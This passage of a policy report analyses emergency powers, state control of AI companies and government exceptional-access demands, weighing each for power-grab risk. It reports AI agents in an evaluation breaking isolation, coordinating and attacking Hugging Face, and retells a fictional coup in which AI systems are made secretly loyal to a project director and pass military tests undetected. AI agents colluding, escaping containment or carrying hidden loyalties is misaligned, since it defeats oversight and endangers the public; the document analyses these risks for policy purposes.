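Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president who wants to keep an emergency in force therefore needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even with those majorities, they would need the votes of 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives to end an emergency that Trump wanted to keep.

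Courts have been slow to limit emergency powers. When Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, 16 states sued, as the New Statesman reported. The Supreme Court let construction continue in the meantime and had not ruled on the merits when Joe Biden ended the emergency in 2021. Judges rarely question whether an emergency is real, but they are more willing to consider whether a statute permits what the president did. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs because the statute he relied on did not permit them.

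### The laws that could reach AI

| Statute | What the president needs | What he may do | What lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that the step serves national defence, but no declared emergency | Make companies put government contracts first, direct supplies, collect information | How far "national defence" stretches |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Whether software and data count as exempt "informational materials" |
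| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | Close communications facilities or take control of them | Whether it covers the internet and data centres |

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the easiest emergency power to use against an AI company. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). In a 2023 order, Biden used the act's information-gathering provisions to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had meant those provisions for surveys of industrial capacity, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could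 also use the act to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a war-mobilization law into a general tool of economic intervention. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. Later that year Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the act as leverage. The act doesn't let the government choose a company's chief executive, but the government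 could have used it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. The Post relied on anonymous officials, and Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* includes a Pentagon official's denial that the conversations took place. If they did, they show how the government can use its power over production to threaten a company over an unrelated matter.

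A president can also use the DPA to avoid notifying Congress. In October 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on oil production that waived the usual notice to Congress for each action, according to the National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*. The memorandum followed an energy emergency he had declared 21 months earlier.

The other two statutes fit AI less well. Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, but the act would be a poor basis for controlling an American company whose system had gone wrong at home. Section 706 dates from the age of telegraphs and radio. Lawyers argued around 2010 over whether it gave the president an "internet kill switch", and no court has settled the question.

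None of these laws plainly authorizes an order to halt a particular AI system, which is what people worried about runaway AI want most. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Existing law therefore seems more useful to a president who wants to exploit an AI company's resources than to an official who wants to stop a dangerous model.

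### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's parliamentary system gives legislators a stronger position. The cabinet can declare an emergency but must ask both houses of Parliament within seven sitting days to confirm it, and either house can end it by majority vote. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it, which Parliament must also confirm. The government must hold a public inquiry after the emergency ends.

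In February 2022 Justin Trudeau's government used Canada's Emergencies Act against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa with trucks. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The government ended the emergency after nine days, but the Federal Court did not rule the declaration unreasonable until January 2024. Parliament acted much faster, but a prime minister normally controls the lower house. Trudeau needed another party's votes because he led a minority government. A leader with a large majority could have expected approval.

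### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so I'd treat the exact size of the effect as uncertain. Both figures are relative increases. If 4 percent of democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

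Emergencies may cause the decline, or would-be autocrats may simply declare more of them. A made-up example shows that the second explanation could produce nearly the whole effect. Would-be autocrats govern for 100 out of 1,000 years of democratic government. They declare emergencies in 20 percent of their years, and other leaders do so in 10 percent. Democracy declines in 30 percent of the would-be autocrats' years and 2 percent of the others', whether or not there is an emergency. Declines then occur in 7.1 percent of emergency years and 4.5 percent of the rest, so decline is 57 percent more likely during emergencies even though they cause none of it.

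Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or past conflicts, but they cannot observe a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney allow for both explanations when they compare emergencies to a fever, a potential symptom of a sick democracy that may also make it sicker. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they applied their findings to Trump's border emergency. They stressed that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's but still thought the risk real.

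*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two are the most likely. On this view, the surveillance system a government builds during an emergency matters more than the emergency itself, because the system may outlast it.

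In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the emergency rules in countries' constitutions. Most constitutions predate the leader who uses them, so the rules are less likely to reflect that leader's motives. Natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where emergency rules gave the executive more advantages. The economists had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. These findings are not proof, because countries with generous emergency rules may differ in other ways, but they are evidence against the assumption that a stronger executive at least saves lives.

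Strict rules can also push leaders towards other methods. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government in India combined formal emergency measures with a stream of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Counting only declared emergencies would miss much of this rule by decree.

### What AI changes

AI can give a leader real grounds to declare an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) describes the incident as one of the events behind calls for more government oversight.

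A president who wanted emergency powers after such an attack could cite a real threat, as Turkey's government could after soldiers attempted a coup in 2016. That government ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, far more people than could have taken part in the coup attempt. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge whether a response to an AI incident was proportionate, because most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs or in classified government tests.

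As with mass cancellations of residence permits, a government could use AI to carry out emergency orders before a court intervened, and reversing the orders could take years. Turkey set up a commission in 2017 to hear appeals from dismissed employees and others, and it took more than five years to work through them. The Canadian banks froze a few hundred accounts in about a week. With AI and access to payment records, a government could identify everyone who had donated to a protest movement and order their accounts frozen the same afternoon.

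### The case for a shutdown power

The best argument for emergency powers over AI is that some incidents may grow faster than ordinary procedures can handle. If a runaway system doubled its number of copies every two hours, a day's delay would leave 4,096 times as many to find. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that at a conference in October 2026, one employee of a frontier AI company speculated that swarms like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take hospital systems offline. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) argues that the government should prepare for AI that escapes control. A company might also hesitate to shut down its most profitable product, or not know that it was responsible for the incident.

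Governments, too, may not know which model to halt in an emergency. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press accounts, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Even an official with the power to halt a model within hours would not have known which one was responsible. She might have done nothing, or stopped every frontier model in the country. Colgan and colleagues also note that backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid.

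California's government published some of the more detailed recommendations in November 2026. Officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order once the danger passed and investigate afterwards. Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies* adds that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. Legislators would still have to pass these recommendations into law.

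The authority to halt an AI model is much less useful for a power grab than the authority to take control of one. A government could still abuse it by shutting down the AI systems that its opponents and newspapers rely on, so the authority to halt models needs limits that do not delay the initial shutdown order.

### Limits that keep the speed

Expiry dates do little to limit emergency powers if legislatures routinely renew them. Congress has reauthorized the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The latest renewal, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended the act only until 11 December 2026, but it was one short clause among dozens on matters such as grain inspection and sport fishing. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times and then wrote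 several of its powers into permanent law.

Time limits on emergency powers work better when an emergency ends automatically and each extension needs a separate vote. The Cato Institute's article cites Pennsylvania, where voters in 2021 capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Senator Mike Lee's proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end national emergencies after 30 days without a vote by Congress. A president would need a majority in both houses to keep an emergency going, whereas now just over a third of one house is enough. By contrast, a DPA amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit controls on the civilian market to one year but let the president add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that the controls were essential.

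Even 21 days is a long time if AI is carrying out the orders, so a narrow list of permitted acts probably matters more than the time limit. To deal with a dangerous model, officials might need to stop a training run, disconnect agents or block access. They would not need the model's weights, its users' conversations or the right to give it new instructions, and the law could withhold these. The Cato article also calls for objective, verifiable findings before anyone can use emergency powers. Evidence that an agent has broken into an outside computer would meet that standard fairly well, while a "serious risk" of losing control leaves much more to an official's judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both California's plan and federal proposals for leaving their triggers undefined.

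Judges can review an order quickly without having to approve it first. In an emergency, for example, American law lets the attorney general authorize foreign intelligence surveillance immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could set a shorter deadline, perhaps 48 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge upheld it. The judge would need access to the technical evidence and to an expert who did not work for the president.

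Officials investigating an AI incident may also collect logs that show what thousands of people asked a system to do. A law could require them to delete this data when the emergency ends, but a model trained on it could still retain information from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete both the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. An emergency law could impose the same duty on the government and have an outside auditor check that no agency had kept a copy.

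## Nationalization and single national projects

*Nationalization* usually means that the state takes over a company or a whole industry. Unlike emergency powers, which are supposed to end, state ownership of an AI company can last indefinitely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure of AI companies unlikely in most democracies. He argues that nationalization usually begins with share stakes, subsidies, government contracts and control over chips, and he thinks that by this definition it has already begun.

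Who owns a company only roughly indicates what officials could do with its AI. The four decisions that matter most for a power grab are who runs the company, how its models behave, who can use the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and whether rivals can stay in business.

### Five degrees of state control

| Form of control | Who appoints the managers | Who sets model behaviour | Who can use the weights | Who can stop rivals |
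|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement dependence | The company's board | The company, though contracts may set terms for government versions | The company, unless a contract gives the government a copy | Nobody, though officials can favour one supplier |
| Non-voting shares | The board and the other shareholders | The company | The company | Nobody, though officials gain a motive to favour the company |
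| Voting shares | A board that officials help to elect | Managers who answer to that board | The company, on terms the board can change | Officials, if they hold large stakes in all the rivals |
| Control of compute | The company's board | The company, under conditions attached to its chips | The company, and perhaps whoever runs the data centre | Officials, by withholding chips |
| Single national project | The president or an agency | The project's director | The director and people with clearance | The government, by absorbing or banning them |

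A company depends on **procurement** when it earns so much from government contracts that it cannot afford to lose them. Officials can then get their way with threats, which they can combine with other powers. In 2026, although the government owned no part of Anthropic, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department put export controls on its models. Axios (2026) describes this treatment as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had to block all access to two of its models until the administration relented, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

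**Non-voting shares** give the state part of a company's profits but no say in its decisions. The nearest American example is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government bought a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government received no seat on the board. Engadget reports that Trump had been calling for Intel's chief executive to resign, and stopped once the government had its stake. The government owned no part of Nvidia when Trump pressed it to reinstate Jensen Huang, so a president evidently doesn't need shares in a company to seek a say in who runs it.

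A financial stake mainly changes what the government wants. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion on a 2 percent stake, which is small next to the federal budget, but $150 billion on a 50 percent stake. A president who boasts about his investments, as Trump does about Intel, might resist the rule even with the smaller stake.

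Voting shares let officials help choose the board, and through it the managers. Some governments also hold a *golden share*, which lets them veto particular decisions, such as a sale of the company to foreign buyers. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. A veto is safer than a majority stake because the holder can block a dangerous model but cannot order the company to build an obedient one.

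**Control of compute**, the chips and data centres that AI needs, gives a state power even over companies in which it owns no stake, because officials who allocate scarce chips can withhold them from any company. India's government gives domestic AI companies access to public computing power, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Such help is harmless while companies can buy chips elsewhere. If the state became the only supplier, a company that offended a minister could lose the computing power it needs to train its next model.

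In a **single national project**, one state-controlled programme develops the country's frontier AI, and the government holds all four powers. How the president and the project's director divide that power can vary.

### The proposals and where they stand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national project in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. The companies might remain nominally private, much as defence contractors do, while their leading researchers worked at a secure site under government direction. He also thought this would be safer than trusting company executives, because the constitutional checks on government had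 lasted for centuries.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that would race to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which is closer to procurement dependence than to state ownership. Congress has not created the programme. Trump launched a "Genesis Mission" in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific research and leaves the companies privately owned.

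Trump has since told *TIME* that he would not nationalize the leading AI companies, but he answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the idea of a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake, on the understanding that other American AI companies would give up similar amounts. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady 2026) reports that OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion and that the deal might need an act of Congress.

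No deal has followed. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump's advisers also disagreed about what to do with the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* relays a report that the treasury secretary wanted to put them into savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well, but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports no decision or earlier talks.

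Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Each would pay in shares equal to half the company. According to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), seven commissioners would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* adds that the government would have as many board seats at each company as the other owners.

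If the commission decided by majority, four people could block major decisions at every large AI company in the country. This would be a strong check on a reckless chief executive, but a president would also be tempted to take control of the commission, especially as the Supreme Court has moved towards letting presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies. TAG24 points out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 percent.

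Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. TAG24 gave the bill "virtually no chance" of passing, and it will lapse in January 2027 when the current Congress ends. Sanders could reintroduce it, but even with majorities in both houses of the next Congress, Democrats would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

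In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should seize AI companies without paying their owners. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, considers the people who control it untrustworthy, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them. His proposal conflicts with US law because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

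Ackerman also objects that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. But confiscation would give that state full control of their technology, under a president many of his readers distrust. Public ownership would answer his objection only if some institution outside the executive controlled the companies.

### One project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers how merging the competing Western projects (in practice, the American ones) into one would affect the speed of the race between developers, the security of their models against theft, and the concentration of power.

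Merging American AI companies into a single project would probably reduce racing between them, in which companies may neglect safety to release a model first. The reduction could be modest, since teams inside one project also compete and the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products if customers can tell which are safer.

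Centralizing AI development could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. A merged project could pool its chips and move faster, which would give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might centralize too. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and China in 30, a lead of six months. If pooling chips cut the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead would grow to 12 months. If China then cut its own time by a quarter, to 22.5 months, the lead would shrink to 4.5 months, shorter than before either country centralized.

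If the United States and China both cut their remaining time by the same fraction *s*, a US lead of *L* months shrinks to (1 − *s*)*L*. Centralizing lengthens the lead only if it saves the United States more months than it saves China. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to bring more bureaucracy and less innovation, and think it might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

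**Security** against theft would probably improve, because a single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on government expertise. If each of three companies independently had a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 percent. A single project would be safer if its chance of theft were below 27 percent. However, it would be a more valuable target, and the Chinese government has the skill and money to keep trying. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralizing is more likely to keep weights from terrorists and criminals than from China.

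Merging the projects would concentrate power further. The merged project would have more resources and no equally skilled rival to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the White House, since a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The government could require the project to license its models widely and submit to checks. But such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later government could drop them more easily.

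Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of this concentration, but they are very uncertain. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. They say they could be wrong if separate companies proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if somebody designed a single project with robust checks.

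Whether a reader favours centralizing may depend on how likely they think an *AI takeover* is, in which AI systems escape control and seize power. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that centralizing cuts this risk by a fifth but raises the risk of a human coup from 4 to 8 percent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of an AI takeover at 30 percent should favour centralizing, because it would cut that risk by 6 percentage points and add only 4 points of coup risk. If they put the takeover risk at 8 percent, centralizing would cut it by only 1.6 points, and they should oppose it. Hadshar and Davidson estimate the risk of doom from AI with the wrong goals at below 10 percent, which helps explain their conclusion.

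Hadshar and Davidson disagree with those who think the debate is pointless because costs will eventually force everyone into one project. If AGI cost each developer $100 billion and earned $250 billion in total, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the government will want to be heavily involved for security reasons, but argue that it can do this through contracts. Four months later, Forethought's report on coups similarly recommended against centralizing unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and favored partnerships with companies over nationalization.

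### How a director could capture the project

In the fictional scenario from the report on coups, the US government places all frontier AI development and computing power under one authority in 2030. It appoints a scientist, Nathan Reeves, to run the programme, called Project Prometheus, and gives him very broad powers. Reeves later deposes the president.

Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation of AI builds that loyalty into the next. The military tests the systems, finds nothing wrong and puts them into drones, tanks and communications networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots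 surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves never had to defeat the government's safeguards openly. Replacing the researchers removed the people who might have reported him, and it looked like an ordinary efficiency gain. The military's tests failed because nobody outside the project could match its human and machine expertise in AI. Even an inspection by the project's own AI would have been unreliable, since that AI might have been loyal to Reeves too. Because the army had only one supplier, all its systems had the same hidden flaw.

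The story is fiction, and each step was chosen so that the coup would succeed. It requires AI that can improve itself with almost no human help, and loyalties that nobody can detect. A private chief executive could also do much of what Reeves did, but a private company would normally have rivals with the skill to inspect its systems, and the army could buy from one of them instead. Reeves had none because the government had removed them.

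A president could also capture the project. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state centralizes frontier AI under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win landslides and to find grounds for prosecuting opponents. He then uses them to stage a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. A rule requiring the director to obey the president would have stopped Reeves, but it would have helped this leader.

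### The case for public control

People who favour public control point out that voters didn't choose the executives who now make these decisions, and can't dismiss a company's founder as they can a president. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reports Sanders's argument that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should be able to slow it down and share in the wealth. Leaving the most capable systems under company leaders' control is also dangerous if those leaders are as likely to seize power as Forethought fears.

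Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) as a historical precedent. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam that would power them. Congress refused, and the federal government later set up the TVA, a public corporation that brought cheap electricity to the region. The TVA shows that a state can run an important technology for decades without using it to seize power. But the precedent is weaker for AI, because controlling electricity does little to help a government persuade voters or replace soldiers.

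AI companies have strengthened the argument about racing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require developers to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a single public owner could pause all development with one order.

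A regulator with the authority Amodei describes could stop every company without owning any of them. Public ownership also lets a government direct what the companies build, whether it wants AI for hospitals and schools or AI to watch its opponents. Ownership therefore needs a better justification than stopping dangerous models.

Better security is a more distinctive benefit, because the government has counter-intelligence skills that companies lack. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it has fuller access to some of those models than the US government does. But Wiblin proposes a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, rather than a government takeover. State control would not guarantee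 secrecy. The Manhattan Project was a military programme with extreme security, yet Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

### When the owner is also the regulator

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as share stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that if the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technologies to develop, and political decisions would replace the market competition that shows what works. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations could address the same concerns, and he warns of dangers to both free speech and innovation.

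Thierer's argument is strong against a single national project but too sweeping against small state shareholdings. A fund that owns 5 percent of a company and cannot vote has no authority over what the company's models output. Lost innovation is also a different problem from a power grab, since a state project could be slow and wasteful and still have better AI than anyone who might resist it. His warning about officials choosing favourites is more relevant to power grabs, because a government that helps its own company outcompete the others removes rivals without banning them.

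Kalash supports small public stakes but sees a conflict of interest. A state that owns part of an AI company may be reluctant to investigate it, break it up or hold it liable for harm. Suppose inspectors find that a model the army already uses sometimes obeys illegal orders, and the treasury owns a third of the company that made it. The inspectors, the army and the treasury all have reasons to keep the finding quiet, and the president is in charge of all three. If the company were private and the army had other suppliers, the inspectors would have fewer powerful colleagues to fear, and a competitor might expose the flaw.

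Kalash would therefore put any public shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, and the government would get no special power to direct what models produce. These limits would prevent much of the conflict, but they would not stop a president from privately pressuring a chief executive, as Trump did without owning any shares.

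A public stake in a company can also become a rescue. In June, Fortune (2026) objected that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". A company that needs public money to survive will find it hard to refuse an improper request from the people who provide it. Kalash would rule out automatic rescues in advance, but a government whose army and tax office run on a company's models could hardly let it fail.

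State ownership would probably also increase secrecy. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, and their shareholders and customers can sue them. A national security project could classify its budget, tests and failures. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into war spending, stopped investigating a Manhattan Project site when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the full details only after he became president two years later. The project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were building. An AI project could eventually need so few people that hardly anyone would be in a position to alert Congress.

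After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up a committee to oversee it, which shows that a legislature can regain some control of a secret project. Centralizing AI may be harder to undo. A government can sell its shares within months, but once it has absorbed the competing companies, new ones would need years to gather the staff, chips and data to catch up. This favours keeping several developers for as long as regulation works, since a government can still merge them later. But a later merger might happen during a crisis, when the president could dictate its terms. The government could reduce that risk by agreeing safeguards for a central project with the legislature in advance, even if it hopes never to create one.

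## Government demands for special access, from encryption to frontier AI

A government that owns no part of an AI company can still demand things from it that no other customer gets. Police and intelligence agencies have made similar demands of phone makers and messaging services for more than thirty years. They want *exceptional access*, a way for the state to get past a protection that still keeps everyone else out. In these earlier disputes, the protection was usually encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key (a long secret number) can read it.

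### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls. It relied on *key escrow*, in which somebody other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The government would split each chip's key in two, giving one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury. Decrypting a call required both parts, which police with legal authority for a wiretap would collect and combine.

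Splitting the key between two agencies protected users against a single corrupt official but much less against a president, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

Each call also had its own temporary key. The chip sent this key with the call in a block of data that only the government could open, and the receiving chip used a checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported that the checksum was too short. A determined user could find a fake block that the receiving chip would accept but from which the police could not recover the key. Criminals could therefore have used the government's strong encryption without giving it access, while everyone else's calls stayed open to wiretaps. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

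### Keys under doormats

Blaze was one of fifteen security experts who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a response to renewed demands from the American and British governments for exceptional access. They pointed out that well-designed systems delete the key after each conversation, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Such access would require somebody to keep the keys, and whoever stored them would become a target for foreign intelligence services. It would also make systems more complicated, which creates new flaws. Other governments would demand the same access.

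A made-up example shows how quickly the risk grows. If 20 governments have access, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of it to a thief or a corrupt insider, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent.

Over five years it is 87 percent.

In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order against Apple over the work iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, who had killed 14 people. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed this limit, which would let a computer try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other phones and that other governments would ask for it. A judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. The FBI then paid an outside company to open the San Bernardino phone and dropped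 its demand, so no higher court decided whether a government can force a company to write code that defeats the company's own safeguards.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to make such demands and bars companies that receive an order from disclosing it. The *Washington Post* revealed in February 2025 that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from the country. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order covering only British users, and Apple said it still could not offer the protection in Britain.

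Phone networks illustrate the risk of building in such access. A 1994 US law requires carriers to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign service with such information can learn which of its spies the FBI is watching. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in the networks, so the wiretap systems don't explain the whole intrusion. Officials responded by advising Americans to use encrypted messaging, though the FBI had spent years seeking access to it.

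A case in Greece was closer to a power grab. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

### The case for access

Governments make these demands mostly because of serious crime. A judge may approve a search of a kidnapper's messages, but encryption can make the search impossible. America's clearing house for reports of online child abuse received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new way of bundling duplicates, but the clearing house also pointed to Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger so that the company itself could not read messages. When encryption prevents a report, the abuse has still happened but nobody sees the evidence.

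Police have other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests. Hacking takes skill and money, which discourages agencies from using it on everyone but also leaves many detectives without help. It is also uncertain how often encryption blocks investigations. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, but admitted in 2018 that it had badly overcounted.

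### Four demands on AI companies

With AI, a government can ask for several kinds of special access.

| Demand | What the state gains | Who else may be at risk | What still restrains the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Evidence about suspects or, with standing access, about everybody | All users, if hackers reach the access system | Courts, where the law requires a warrant |
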